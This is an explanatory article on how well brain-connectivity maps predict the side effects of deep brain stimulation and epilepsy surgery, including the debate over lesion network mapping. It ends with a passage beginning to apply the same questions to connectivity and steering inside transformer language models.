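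The team then searched the whole brain and found that harmful settings were more connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, the caudate nucleus, the hippocampus and parts of the cerebellum involved in cognition. The resulting map resembled the earlier map of amnesia-causing lesions more than expected by chance, with a correlation of 0.66 across voxels (P = 0.017). Other researchers have since re-analysed Reich's map to find out how much of it is specific to cognitive decline.

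To make the map usable in a clinic, the team converted it into a "heat map" of the area around the electrode. The value at voxel v is

H(v) = F[corr(Cᵥ, M)]

where Cᵥ is the whole-brain connectivity map of that voxel, M is the map of cognitive decline, and F is Fisher's transformation. A patient's risk score is the average of H over the VTA. All the connectome calculations are then finished in advance, and scoring a new setting takes less than a second. Risk was highest towards the front and bottom of the subthalamic nucleus and lowest towards the back and top.

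The test used 33 other patients, all from Würzburg, who had completed a 144-point dementia scale before surgery and a year later. Risk scores correlated with decline at r = 0.39 (P = 0.028). On average, the third of patients with the highest risk scores lost 4.5 points, and each of the other two thirds lost about 1 point.

### What r = 0.39 means for one patient

With an r of 0.39, the risk score accounted for at most 15% of the variation among patients. The group averages and spreads in the paper imply that the one-year change had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, which is the typical error from predicting the average decline for every patient. The best possible use of the risk score would only reduce that error to about 3.8 points, because the error is multiplied by √(1 − r²), or 0.92.

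If scores and outcomes are roughly normally distributed, an r of 0.39 means that in a random pair of patients, the one with the higher risk score will have declined more about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 33 patients, the 95% confidence interval for r is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.65.

This test also compared different people, whereas a neurologist would use the map to choose between settings for one person. The map could do better at that, because differences in age and the course of the disease would no longer add noise, or worse, because the available settings may be only a few millimetres apart. We can't tell which from these data, because each of the 33 patients had only one setting.

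Reich's team explored the clinical use by simulating all 16 pairings of a left and a right contact for each of the 11 patients at highest risk. Eight patients had an alternative pairing that would have put them in a lower risk group. This shows that changing contacts can lower the score, but not that it would improve memory.

One of the 11 patients happened to return to the clinic, having lost 11 points in the year since surgery. Guided by the map, the team moved the current to the next contact on the right electrode. Two weeks later the patient had regained 5 of the 11 points (the figure legends give 7), and stimulation still relieved motor symptoms by 48%, compared with 52% before. A single retest in a patient who had been doing unusually badly is weak evidence, and Reich and colleagues present it only as an illustration. Earlier studies had already recommended moving to a higher contact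 when cognition declines, which would have led to the same change if the paper numbers contacts from the tip upwards, as is usual. Nobody had tested whether the map outperforms such rules.

### Mood, speech and gait

Irmen and colleagues used a stricter test and more patients, following 116 people with Parkinson's disease in Berlin, Queensland and Cologne. The patients filled in a depression questionnaire before surgery and again about seven months later, on average. Scores improved in 65 patients and worsened in 41. Worsening was associated with stimulation of fibres that run to the left prefrontal cortex.

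The team built its map from the Berlin and Queensland patients and kept the 36 Cologne patients out of every modelling decision. Forecasts for the Cologne patients correlated with their actual changes at 0.36, close to Reich's figure. Excluding three patients who had other reasons for low mood or anxiety lowered the correlation to 0.28. The paper reports this lower correlation as significant, though with 33 patients it would not be significant in an ordinary two-sided test.

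Accuracy also depended heavily on which centres supplied the training data. A map built from Berlin data alone predicted the Queensland outcomes at 0.52, but one built from Berlin and Cologne data predicted them at only 0.20. More data should have improved the forecast, so the higher figure was probably partly due to luck.

In leave-one-out tests, the forecasts for individual patients were off by about 4.1 points on average. Predicting the average change for everyone would have been off by about 4.7 points, assuming the changes were roughly normally distributed with their standard deviation of 5.9. A much simpler measure, the number of voxels of activated tissue inside the subthalamic nucleus, did almost as well as the connectivity score. It correlated with mood improvement at 0.29, compared with 0.33 for the leave-one-out connectivity forecasts. The connectivity score may therefore partly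 reflect whether the current stayed on target.

Some side effects appear at once, so a clinician can test for them at each electrode contact. *Structural Connectivity Patterns of Side Effects Induced by Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* (2022) compared 168 contacts in 21 patients, using fibre tracking from the patients' own scans. Contacts that caused side effects largely overlapped in position with those that did not, but their connections differed. For example, contacts that caused slurred speech were more likely to connect to the supplementary motor area, a region at the top of the frontal lobe that helps start movements. Like the ten-patient comparison in Reich's study, this analysis separated settings whose effects were already known and did not forecast side effects in new patients. The 168 contacts also amount to far fewer than 168 independent cases, because each brain had eight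 of them.

*Probabilistic mapping of tremor control and gait ataxia risk* (Weigl, Pistorius and colleagues, 2026) helps show how well location predicts side effects when it is modelled as carefully as connectivity, although in a different disease. The team studied 73 people with essential tremor, a common disorder that makes the hands shake. Under stimulation, 32 of them had noticeable gait ataxia, an unsteady walk. The team used no connectome. At each voxel, they compared patients whose VTAs covered it with patients whose VTAs did not, then described each patient's VTA by the mix of harmful and harmless voxels inside it.

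This location model accounted for 19% of the variation in gait worsening in left-out patients (r = 0.44). That is slightly higher than the figures for cognition and mood, but the test was easier because it left out one patient at a time rather than a separate group. Judging by the methods section, the team also seems to have drawn the voxel map once from all 73 patients, in which case the map included data from each left-out patient. The same model accounted for 45% of the variation when it was fitted to all patients at once, which shows how much of an apparent association can disappear in new cases.

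When Weigl and colleagues added age, tremor severity before surgery, and the strength and frequency of stimulation, the share rose to 49%. Stronger current was associated with worse gait, but not with better tremor control. A clinician worried about gait may therefore do better to use the lowest current that works than to rely on any map. Current strength is also the most important baseline for a connectivity forecast to beat, and neither Reich's nor Irmen's main test included it.

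Connectivity studies of gait are less advanced. *Functional and Structural Connectivity Correlates of Axial Symptom Outcomes* (Perez Rodriguez Garcia, Middlebrooks and colleagues, 2025) examined 19 people with Parkinson's disease three years after surgery on a different target, the globus pallidus. Posture and gait worsened more in patients whose VTAs had more fibres to Crus II, a part of the cerebellum (r = 0.61). The study did not test this correlation in new patients. Fibre connections to the supplementary motor area were associated with improvement, but functional connections to the same area were associated with worsening.

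### When the benefit and the cost share a pathway

A forecast helps a clinician only if some stimulation setting keeps the benefit and avoids the harm. Reich's ten patients had such settings, but *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects* (Meyer, Albares and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where such a setting may not exist.

Nineteen people with Parkinson's disease, tested with brain stimulation on and off, had to press a button as fast as possible when they saw a green diamond and hold still when they saw a green cross. Stimulation made them react faster, which helps because the disease makes movements hard to start. It also raised the share of wrong presses from 7.1% to 9.3%. Meyer and colleagues attribute both changes to the brain's automatic restraint on reacting before it is clear what to do. Too much of this restraint slows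 movement, but reducing it too far makes people impulsive.

For the 15 patients with usable scans, the team scored each fibre in a normative connectome by whether patients in whom it was stimulated more strongly also showed larger changes in behaviour. The top-scoring fibres for faster reactions and those for wrong presses both ran mainly between the subthalamic nucleus and the supplementary and pre-supplementary motor areas. If the same fibres produce both effects, switching to a different contact cannot reduce wrong presses without also giving up some of the gain in speed.

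The evidence that connectivity predicts the harm is stronger than the evidence that it predicts the benefit. Across the 15 patients, the fibre scores correlated with the increase in wrong presses at 0.73 and with the gain in speed at 0.76. In leave-one-out tests, the correlation with wrong presses fell to 0.62 and the correlation with speed was no longer significant. The trade-off also concerns only the speed of starting a movement. Overall motor symptoms improved by 60% on average, and this improvement was not significantly related to connectivity, so a patient might avoid impulsivity and keep most of the treatment's value.

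### The patient's own connectome or an average one

Most of these forecasts use an average map of other people's brains, which is convenient because hospitals rarely scan a patient's fibres before surgery and cannot easily do so once the electrode is in. Wang and colleagues tested whether using an average map makes the forecasts less accurate. They studied 33 patients from London, Mainz and New York who had all had fibre scans before surgery. They forecast each patient's motor improvement in three ways, using the patient's own fibres, an average of 85 other people with Parkinson's disease, or an average of 32 healthy young adults scanned on specialised equipment.

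In leave-one-out tests, the forecasts correlated with actual improvement at 0.43 with patients' own connectomes, 0.31 with the healthy average and 0.25 with the Parkinson's average. These differences were not statistically significant, and the ranking changed when the map included only beneficial connections. The correlation then rose to 0.43 with the healthy average and fell to 0.35 with patients' own connectomes. An individual scan shows the patient's own anatomy but is noisier than an average, and with 33 patients the two effects are hard to tell apart.

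This result is about motor benefit and may not hold for side effects. Wang and colleagues also estimated how strongly each patient's electrodes were connected to a given region, using both the individual and the healthy-average connectomes. Across patients, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.57 for the primary motor cortex. The correlation fell steadily towards the front of the brain, to 0.21 for part of the prefrontal cortex. The most important connections in Irmen's depression map are in the prefrontal cortex, and the anterior cingulate in Reich's map is also frontal. An average connectome could therefore be adequate for forecasting effects on movement but poor at forecasting effects on mood or thinking.

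Average connectomes can also miss entire pathways. *A human subcortical connectome at 400 μm resolution* (Maffei, Gong and colleagues, 2026) traced 44 pathways around the usual DBS targets, using scans of donated brain hemispheres that were far more detailed than is possible in a living person. Several of the smaller pathways could not be reconstructed from a widely used set of scans of living volunteers, so a forecast based on those scans could not have implicated them. The new atlas gives plausible explanations for some side effects. For instance, sites where stimulation causes nausea or flashes of light overlap with the optic tract, which carries signals from the eyes. The team only compared the atlas with sites already known to cause side effects and did not use it to forecast any.

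### Language and memory after epilepsy surgery

In temporal lobe epilepsy, surgeons often remove the front of one temporal lobe, including most of the hippocampus. When they operate on the side that controls language, 30 to 50% of patients lose some ability afterwards, most often the ability to name things. Binding, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of temporal lobe epilepsy surgery on picture naming*, tried to classify patients by whether they would have this loss.

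The team reconstructed each of 44 patients' fibres from a scan taken before surgery, then deleted those that passed through the tissue the surgeon removed. This resembles a simulated ablation, and it let the team calculate how each patient's network had changed. The measures included the loss in each region's degree, which the paper calls strength, and the change in its betweenness centrality, which counts how often the region lies on the shortest path between two others. A classifier then used these changes to separate patients whose naming declined from those whose naming did not.

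The classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who declined above one who did not, with chance at 0.5. Three months after surgery, the AUC was 0.79 using ordinary clinical facts, such as age and the naming score before surgery, and adding the network measures raised it to 0.84. At twelve months, the AUC was 0.77 using clinical facts and 0.86 using the loss of strength alone.

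There are reasons to doubt these gains. Loss of strength was the best predictor at twelve months but the worst at three months, when its AUC was 0.62. At twelve months, combining it with the clinical facts and the other network measures lowered the AUC to 0.72. The team also tried 5,000 combinations of model settings and reported the one with the highest AUC, which favours chance results when only 11 of 37 patients had declined. They outlined the removed tissue on scans taken after the operation. A surgeon forecasting side effects beforehand would have to use the planned resection, and operations do not always follow the plan exactly.

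An earlier study, *Imaging language pathways predicts postoperative naming deficits*, used only information available before surgery. It found that patients whose language fibres were more concentrated on the side of the operation lost more naming ability than those with connections on both sides. This suggests that a connectome could also be used to measure what remains to take over the lost function.

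Most of the evidence on memory explains losses after surgery rather than predicting them. *Linking Memory Impairment to Structural Connectivity in Extrahippocampal Temporal Lobe Epilepsy Surgery* (Foit, Gau and colleagues, 2025) examined 55 patients whose surgeons had spared the hippocampus to protect memory. Poorer verbal memory after surgery was associated with estimated damage to two fibre tracts on the left, including the fornix, the main output of the hippocampus. The study did not test whether this damage would predict memory in new patients. According to *Cross‐material memory prediction*, the most consistent predictor of verbal memory loss after left temporal surgery is the patient's memory score beforehand, because people with good memories have more to lose. A forecast from connectivity would have to be more accurate than one based on that score.

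Cutting a connection does not always do harm. *Impact of anterior callosal disconnection on picture naming* followed 51 people after surgery on the frontal lobe. Naming improved on average, and no damaged region or tract was associated with decline. Disconnection in the front of the corpus callosum, which connects the two hemispheres, was associated with better naming. Seizures can disrupt healthy tissue far from where they start, so cutting a route they travel along may restore function there. A connectome can show that two regions will be disconnected, but predicting the effect also requires knowing whether the connection was useful.

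### Trials that choose the target in advance

All the studies so far were retrospective. The decisive test would assign some patients to settings chosen from a connectivity map and others to settings chosen in the usual way. *Comparative evaluation of standardized imaging-guided contact selection for subthalamic deep brain stimulation* (Brandt, Piotrowsky and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a related randomised crossover trial, in which each patient will try the settings under comparison in random order. However, imaging can guide the choice of contact by position alone, so a good result would not necessarily show that connectivity helps.

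Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) is easier to study in this way because it needs no surgery. A coil held against the scalp induces currents in the cortex beneath, and the operator can aim it at a different spot for each patient. Raij, Komulainen and colleagues (2025) write in *Individualised network connectivity-based targeting to improve outcomes of transcranial magnetic stimulation* that randomised trials in depression have yet to show a clinical benefit from aiming by connectivity. More encouragingly, *Target Engagement in a Head-to-head Clinical Trial* found that patients whose stimulation site was more strongly connected to the targeted circuit before treatment had greater relief from anxiety. But the trial randomised patients between two targets, not between strong and weak connections, so the link is still a correlation.

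*Neuroimaging-Guided Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* pooled randomised trials of image-guided TMS and found no significant advantage over sham treatment. Trials that chose the target from each patient's own connectivity tended to do better than those that used fixed coordinates, but the review treats this pattern as a hypothesis. *Prospective open-label trial of personalised connectivity-guided transcranial magnetic stimulation therapy for migraine* (Zhen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used each patient's connectivity to choose the target. Because the trial was open-label, participants knew which treatment they were receiving, and their expectations could have affected the results.

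These TMS studies mainly test whether connectivity can increase the benefit of treatment. They are poorly suited to testing whether it can forecast harm, because TMS causes so little. The review of obsessive-compulsive disorder found no serious adverse events with any targeting method. A trial of side-effect forecasts would need a treatment that often causes side effects, such as DBS for tremor, and follow-up long enough to detect slow effects on gait or thinking.

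## Do these brain maps describe the symptom or only the connectome?

Most of the functional maps described so far use different lesions or stimulation sites for each symptom but the same normative connectome. In December 2024, the neuroscientist Martijn van den Heuvel began to suspect that the connectome determines most of the result. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, he was testing lesion network mapping (LNM) on his own dataset when he noticed that a published psychosis network looked much like the ones for addiction and depression. He kept finding the same regions in other papers, even for conditions as different as migraine and vertigo.

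In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) traced the resemblance to the arithmetic of the method. The maps they re-analysed include one of a side effect, Reich's map of cognitive decline after deep brain stimulation.

### LNM as a single multiplication

The standard software takes 10 to 12 hours to process 50 lesions because it goes through the scans of all 1,000 healthy people again for each lesion. Nearly all of this work is repeated, since the correlation between two regions in the healthy sample does not depend on the patient. A program can instead compute every correlation once, average it over the healthy people, and store the results in a square matrix C with one row and one column for each region. To find what a lesion is connected to, the program then looks up the row for the lesion's region, or averages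 the rows if the lesion covers several regions.

Suppose the lesion of patient s covers k regions. Write it as a vector mₛ with 1/k in each of those regions and 0 everywhere else. The lesion's connectivity map is then mₛ × C. Stacking the vectors of all the patients gives a matrix M, and adding up the patients' maps gives

LNM = Σ(M × C)

where Σ adds the rows, one per patient. Van den Heuvel and colleagues checked this shortcut against the standard software on 100 real and 100 synthetic lesions. The two versions agreed at an average correlation of 0.96, and the shortcut took less than ten seconds for 50 lesions.

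The order of the steps makes no difference, so one can also add up the lesions first and multiply afterwards. If nᵢ is the number of lesions at region i, the map's value at region r is

LNMᵣ = Σᵢ nᵢCᵢᵣ

If the lesions hit every region equally often, nᵢ is a constant and the map is just that constant times the sum of row r, which is the region's degree. Real lesions are never spread so evenly. But we can write nᵢ as the average n̄ plus a deviation eᵢ, which gives

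LNMᵣ = n̄dᵣ + Σᵢ eᵢCᵢᵣ

where dᵣ is the degree of region r. The first term has the same pattern for every disorder. Anything specific to one disorder has to be in the second term, and when lesions are widely scattered, the positive and negative deviations largely cancel.

In van den Heuvel's simulations, maps from just ten scattered lesions correlated with the row sums of C at more than 0.44. With 20 to 25 lesions, a typical number for a lesion network mapping study, the correlation exceeded 0.62.

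### An example with five regions

A hypothetical brain has a hub H and two small networks, one containing A1 and A2 and the other B1 and B2. The hub correlates at 0.6 with each of the other four regions. Regions in the same network correlate at 0.5, regions in different networks at 0.1, and every region with itself at 1. One group of patients has lesions at A1 and B1. A second group, with a different symptom, has lesions at A2 and B2.

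| | H | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of C for A1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Row of C for B1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Map for lesions at A1 and B1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Map for lesions at A2 and B2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| First map minus second | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Row sums of C | 3.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Both maps peak at H, although nobody has a lesion there and the two groups share no lesion sites. An investigator who saw only one of the maps might conclude that the symptom arises at H. Subtracting one map from the other removes H and leaves only the places where the groups differ.

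With five regions, the lesion sites still stand out almost as much as the hub, because each correlates perfectly with itself. This matters less in a larger brain. Suppose each network has 50 regions and the hub correlates with all of them at 0.5 (0.6 would be impossible with so many regions). Twenty lesions, ten in each network, then give a map with 10 at the hub, 6.5 at each lesioned region and 6 everywhere else. Twenty lesions at entirely different sites, again ten in each network, give the same values, with the 6.5s at the new sites. The two maps correlate at 0.74.

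### What the published maps look like

Van den Heuvel's team found 201 papers on LNM and its variants and collected 102 maps from 72 of them. Some maps started from lesions, while those made with the variants started from stimulation sites, shrunken tissue or the coordinates of unusual brain activity.

Of the 102 maps, 78 had a significant "trace of degree", meaning that they correlated with the row sums of a widely used connectome more than chance would explain. Neighbouring places in a brain map have similar values, so two smooth maps can easily match by chance. To account for this, the team rotated maps at random over the surface of the brain and counted how often a rotated map matched as well as the real one.

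The maps' correlation with degree varied widely. It was highest, at 0.96 or 0.97, for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Those maps were built from places where a patient's cortex differed from the norm. Almost everyone has such deviations scattered across the cortex, and healthy volunteers' deviations produced very similar maps. The correlation was between 0.70 and 0.82 for three addiction maps, 0.70 for spatial neglect, 0.44 for depression in multiple sclerosis and only 0.12 for amnesia.

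About half of the amnesia lesions were in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Clustered lesions do not sample C evenly, so they yield a map of whichever network they lie in. Van den Heuvel and colleagues treat this as another form of the same problem and report that the amnesia and psychosis maps correlate at 0.95 to 0.98 with the summed rows of their own lesion sites. LNM is supposed to compute those summed rows, so the high correlation confirms the formula but does not show whether the network is specific to amnesia.

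Randomisation gave more direct evidence. One published map locates a network for a disturbed sense of agency, in which patients lose the will to move or feel that someone else controls their movements. When the team moved those lesions to random places a thousand times, the new maps typically correlated with the original at 0.75. With random sites generated from scratch, the typical correlation was 0.84. The team also kept the original lesions and scrambled the connectome, roughly preserving the number of connections each region had but changing which regions they led to. The resulting maps still correlated with the originals at 0.66 for neglect, 0.72 for addiction and 0.94 for autism.

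Van den Heuvel and colleagues regressed the maps on nine generic properties of the connectome: two measures of degree, four large modules (groups of regions that correlate with each other) and three gradients (smooth patterns of variation across the brain). On average, a weighted sum of these nine accounted for 93% of the variation within a map, which is the most quoted figure. For maps based on symptom scores, it accounted for 79%. They conclude that the published networks contain no substantive information beyond these generic properties.

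That conclusion goes further than the regression allows. Nine properties could account for 93% of an amnesia map and 93% of a map of visual loss even if the two maps mixed them very differently, just as three numbers can describe both red and blue on a screen. The maps also resemble each other less than The Transmitter suggested when it described the method as producing a nearly identical map for any condition. The average correlation between two of the 102 maps, ignoring its sign, was 0.40, which corresponds to 16% of their variation. Still, a typical map correlated at more than 0.6 with 24 of the others.

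A better test of specificity is to compare the maps with a null model, here a large number of maps made from random lesions. The team had lesion data for 78 maps, not necessarily the same 78 as before. Of these, 70 did not differ significantly from the random-lesion maps, even under a lenient criterion that did not correct for the thousands of comparisons. When the random lesions also had to fall in the same large modules as the real ones, in the same proportions, the number rose to 71. These results are harder to dismiss than the 93%, because they concern the second term of the formula, where any specific information would have to be.

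### The map of cognitive decline

Reich's map belongs to the symptom-score variant of LNM. In matrix form, and ignoring a rescaling at each voxel, this is

sLNM = s × (M × C)

where s is the row of patients' scores, standardised so that they average zero. Since the scores add up to zero, the n̄ term disappears, and one might hope that the hub problem disappears with it.

The rows of C are far from independent. Large groups of regions rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the differences between rows. The strongest pattern, the first principal component (PC1), resembles degree (0.82). Any weighted sum of rows tends towards PC1, even if the weights are random, because a pattern's expected share of the sum grows with the square of its strength. If C had only three patterns, with strengths of 3, 2 and 1, random weights would on average give them shares in the ratio 9:4:1,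 so the first would supply nearly two thirds of the map.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues found that Reich's map correlates at 0.64 with degree and at 0.92 with PC1, so PC1 accounts for 85% of the map's variation across the brain. Reich's map also correlates at 0.73 with a map of reduced risk of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) derived from veterans with brain lesions.

This undermines part of the case Reich's team made for a memory circuit, which was that their map correlates at 0.66 with a map of lesions that cause amnesia. The PTSD map matches theirs more closely, even though PTSD has no obvious connection with working memory. The anterior cingulate cortex, which stood out in their search of the whole brain, is also one of the regions that turn up most often in LNM maps of every kind.

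This criticism applies less to Reich's subiculum result, because the team chose that region beforehand rather than picking it from a whole-brain map. Still, if the harmful and harmless settings differed along PC1, they would also differ in their connectivity to the subiculum and many other regions.

### What the defenders subtract

Shan Siddiqi, a Harvard psychiatrist who has co-authored more than 30 LNM papers, and Michael Fox, one of the method's developers, responded to the critique by reanalysing their own data with help from neuroimaging statisticians. They posted the result in February 2026, stating in the title that the foundations of LNM "remain sound". The Transmitter reported in April that they had tested the hypothesis that LNM findings are disease-specific against the hypothesis that the method is mathematically flawed, and had concluded that the critics misunderstood how people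 use LNM.

They mainly object that van den Heuvel's team left out specificity testing, which compares lesions causing one symptom with lesions causing others. In the five-region example, this step is subtracting the second map from the first. Suppose we add a sixth region, X, which correlates at 0.4 with A1 and B1 and at 0.1 with A2 and B2, and suppose the first symptom arises when X loses its input. X scores 0.8 in the first map, behind the hub and both lesion sites, so it would not stand out. It scores 0.2 in the second map. The difference is 0.6, the highest value in the subtracted map.

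Aaron Boes, who introduced LNM, told The Transmitter that its convergence on the typical connectome was a known problem and that well-matched comparison groups deal with it. That may be true of careful studies, but readers could not always tell which studies were careful. Fox conceded that the developers had never published a clear "cookbook" for the analysis and that readers could easily miss the importance of the specificity test.

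Van den Heuvel does not accept that more testing can solve the problem. One reason is that the usual comparison group contains lesions from many disorders, so its map is close to the row sums. A specificity test therefore checks whether a map differs from the row sums, whereas the preceding test checked whether it differs from zero. He and his colleagues regard the two tests as nearly redundant, but by the logic of the subtraction, the investigator needs a comparison with the row sums.

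Their simulations are stronger evidence. They generated sets of 50 synthetic lesions, which had caused no symptom, with varying amounts of overlap, and ran the standard tests on each set. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is 0 for lesions that don't overlap and 1 for identical ones. When the average Dice coefficient was only 0.16, 64% of the sets passed every test and yielded a significant "network". When it was above 0.25, 97% did.

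The tests are so easy to pass partly because the connectome includes so many people. Investigators often count a voxel as connected to a lesion if its t-value exceeds 7. For a given connection strength, t grows with the square root of the number of people, so with 1,000 healthy people, an average connection of just 0.22 standard deviations is enough. For a typical set of synthetic lesions, 64% of the brain passed.

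The conventional tests can detect that a group's lesions cluster in some part of the brain, which simply plotting the lesions would also show. They do not establish that a distant region explains the symptom.

Comparing two disorders by subtraction also removes any hub that really does contribute to both. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, has since posted a preprint with colleagues showing that symptom-based maps for unrelated conditions converge on a similar pattern. She thinks the shared pattern may be interesting in itself. Van den Heuvel and colleagues had already argued that this convergence would occur whatever the biology, since a scrambled connectome produces it as well. Hubs could still have a role in many disorders, but LNM would give much the same answer whether or not they do.

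### Null models and the "robust" method

Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash proposed a more formal remedy in the same journal. They suggested comparing each map, voxel by voxel, with maps from randomly placed lesions. They have a stake in this, because a depression map they published in 2023 is among those with a large trace of degree (0.74).

*Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) applied a similar idea. Conventional LNM uses the same overlap threshold everywhere in the brain, so hubs pass it easily and other regions rarely do. Cui's team instead moved each lesion to a random place, keeping its size and shape, and adjusted the positions until the lesions overlapped one another about as much as the real ones did. They repeated this 10,000 times for each symptom and kept a voxel only if the real lesions were connected to it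 more consistently than the random ones. The threshold is therefore higher for hubs than for poorly connected regions.

For three symptoms, some brain regions survived the test. Lesions from 40 people with visual deficits pointed to the visual cortex and the thalamic nucleus that relays signals from the eyes. Lesions from 43 people with amnesia pointed to the hippocampus and the cingulate cortex, and data from 20 people who stutter pointed to the putamen, a deep nucleus involved in movement. No regions survived for migraine, for 100 synthetic lesions, or for 100 lesions drawn from a mixture of conditions, although both sets of 100 lesions had shown high overlap before the test.

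These results are compatible with the critique, in which 8 of 78 maps also beat random lesions. Of the maps mentioned above, the one for amnesia showed the least trace of degree, so it was a good candidate to pass. The failure for migraine is harder to interpret because the input was only 11 coordinates where earlier studies had found less grey matter, and so few points might fail the test even if a migraine network exists. Cui's team assembled data on ten conditions, but the main results cover only six. They omit addiction and neglect, whose published maps closely resemble the row sums.

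A map can also pass the test just because the lesions are where one would expect. The test compares them with lesions placed at random anywhere in the brain, but strokes follow the arteries, and people with visual deficits mostly have damage in the visual system. Finding the visual cortex in people with visual deficits shows that the method works, but simply overlaying the lesions could have found it too.

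The second half of the method deals with this better. It compares two related symptoms and tests the difference by randomly reassigning which lesion caused which symptom. The lesions and the connectome stay the same, so neither arteries nor hubs can produce a difference on their own. The team applied it to anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their deficit. They compared 95 people unaware of paralysis with 24 unaware of blindness, estimated the component common to both maps and removed it by regression. What remained was mainly in the motor network for the paralysis group and in the visual network for the blindness group. The common component was strongest in a part of the cingulate cortex that other researchers have linked to the sense of one's own body.

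Lesion data have no known right answer, so the team also tested the method on ordinary brain-scanning experiments, where the expected networks are well established. Maps for remembering words, faces and locations correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.80 before the regression and at 0 after it. The maps left after the regression matched the terms "word", "face" and "spatial" better than any others in a large database of brain activity, though the correlations were modest (0.33, 0.19 and 0.13).

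Van den Heuvel and colleagues' objection in principle to null models is unconvincing. They argued that LNM has only two ingredients, the lesions (M) and the connectome (C), and that only the lesions can vary because C is fixed. Random lesions all give much the same map, so in their view these lesions don't span a wide enough range of alternatives for a valid test. But a null model should show what happens if the symptom makes no difference, and if the result is nearly the same map every time, even a small departure from it is detectable. They also overlooked a third ingredient that label shuffling introduces, the link between each lesion and its symptom. Their own finding about the 70 maps also depends on a null model.

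František Váša of King's College London, who has not used LNM, told The Transmitter that the truth is somewhere between the two camps' positions. In April, Siddiqi and Fox were still waiting for a formal response from the critics and hoped to publish their reanalysis alongside it. Cui and colleagues cite three further replies from January and February, all arguing that the critique overstated how similar the maps are.

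Practice already seems to be changing. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* (July 2026) compared 21 cases with 97 control lesions that had not caused such symptoms and with control locations chosen at random and matched for size. In October, Hirabayashi (2026) argued in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* that no null model can fix LNM's reliance on correlations. Because of it, LNM cannot identify which connected region causes the symptom or whether treatment should excite or inhibit that region. The review proposes testing candidate circuits in animals first, where researchers can switch particular cells and pathways on or off.

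### A specific map and a useful score

People in this debate often conflate two claims about a brain map. One is that the map is specific to a disorder, meaning that its peaks identify the circuit behind that disorder and no other. The other is that a score computed from the map predicts outcomes in new patients.

The critique seriously weakens the first claim, more so for maps from scattered abnormalities in psychiatric conditions than for maps from clustered lesions with a well-defined symptom. Anyone who aims a stimulator at a map's peak relies on this claim. Van den Heuvel and colleagues note that the peaks proposed as targets for addiction and epilepsy also appear when one simply adds up the connectome, and they want researchers to reassess such targets before using them in place of established ones. VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders*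 (2026) reports that colleagues who commented on the findings want to "apply the brakes".

The criticism largely doesn't affect the second claim, because the critics compared maps with other maps, not scores with patients' outcomes. Fox made this point in January when he told The Transmitter that the most important test of a brain map is whether it helps patients. A predictor can be useful without being specific. For example, age predicts disability after a stroke even though it also predicts cataracts and hearing loss.

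Reich's forecast for 33 new patients therefore stands at a correlation of 0.39, with all the uncertainty it had before. Nor does the 0.92 tell us that the forecast comes from PC1. A patient's score is the correlation between the connectivity profile p of the stimulated tissue and the map, and it splits exactly into two parts:

score = 0.92 × corr(p, PC1) + 0.39 × corr(p, rest)

where "rest" is the part of the map unrelated to PC1, and the second weight is √(1 − 0.92²). (That it equals the forecast's correlation of 0.39 is a coincidence.) All the electrodes are in or near the same small nucleus. If their profiles match PC1 about equally well, then most of the differences between patients' scores come from the rest of the map, despite its smaller weight. If they differ mainly in how well they match PC1, the score is generic.

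Even if a generic score forecasts side effects accurately, a neurologist could use it only to tell that one contact is riskier than another, not whether the risk is to memory, mood or speech. To test whether the maps are specific to each symptom, investigators could record several side effects in the same patients, build a map for each, and check whether the memory map predicts memory loss better than the mood map does.

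The critique may also help explain why functional maps did so poorly at predicting symptoms after a stroke. Multiplying lesions by C shrinks the differences between them, except those that lie along the connectome's leading patterns. Two lesions in the same network get similar maps, even if one weakens the hand and the other the leg. Ridge regression, which Salvalaggio's team used, recovers such differences poorly, while a plain outline of the lesion preserves them. Pini and colleagues improved the starting points of their maps but still multiplied those starting points by a connectome from healthy people, which fits their finding that prediction did not improve. Boes, however, says his laboratory often finds that LNM adds predictive value in independent samples.

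Rescoring the same 33 patients with PC1 in place of Reich's map would be easy for someone with the data, and could settle much of this question for the map of cognitive decline. If the correlation with decline stayed near 0.39, the ten patients whose settings produced the map would have contributed little to the forecast. If it fell clearly, the map would contain information about cognition that the connectome alone does not, though with only 33 patients the fall would have to be large to be convincing.

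## What counts as connectivity inside a transformer, and how well does it predict an intervention's effect?

Researchers can read the connections of the transformer they plan to change, whereas clinicians usually use a connectome from other people. But almost all of a transformer's components are connected, because each can influence any later one through the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, counted about 630 million such pairs in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. These links vary in strength, depending on how much the direction one component writes overlaps with the direction the other reads.

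### A first-order forecast

Suppose a researcher steers a model by adding αd_f to the residual stream, where d_f is the direction of feature f. Let u_j be the total input to a later neuron or feature j (the reader) before any threshold applies, and let φ_j be the function that gives u_j from the state of the stream at the point of the push. The forecast is

Δu_j ≈ α ∇φ_j · d_f

The gradient ∇φ_j points in the direction in which u_j rises fastest. Its dot product with d_f is the rate at which u_j changes along d_f, and α is the distance moved. If the reader takes its input directly from the stream, the gradient is the reader's weight vector. The forecast is then exact, apart from the rescaling that most models apply before each layer.

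Take a stream with only two dimensions and a push along d = (1, 0).

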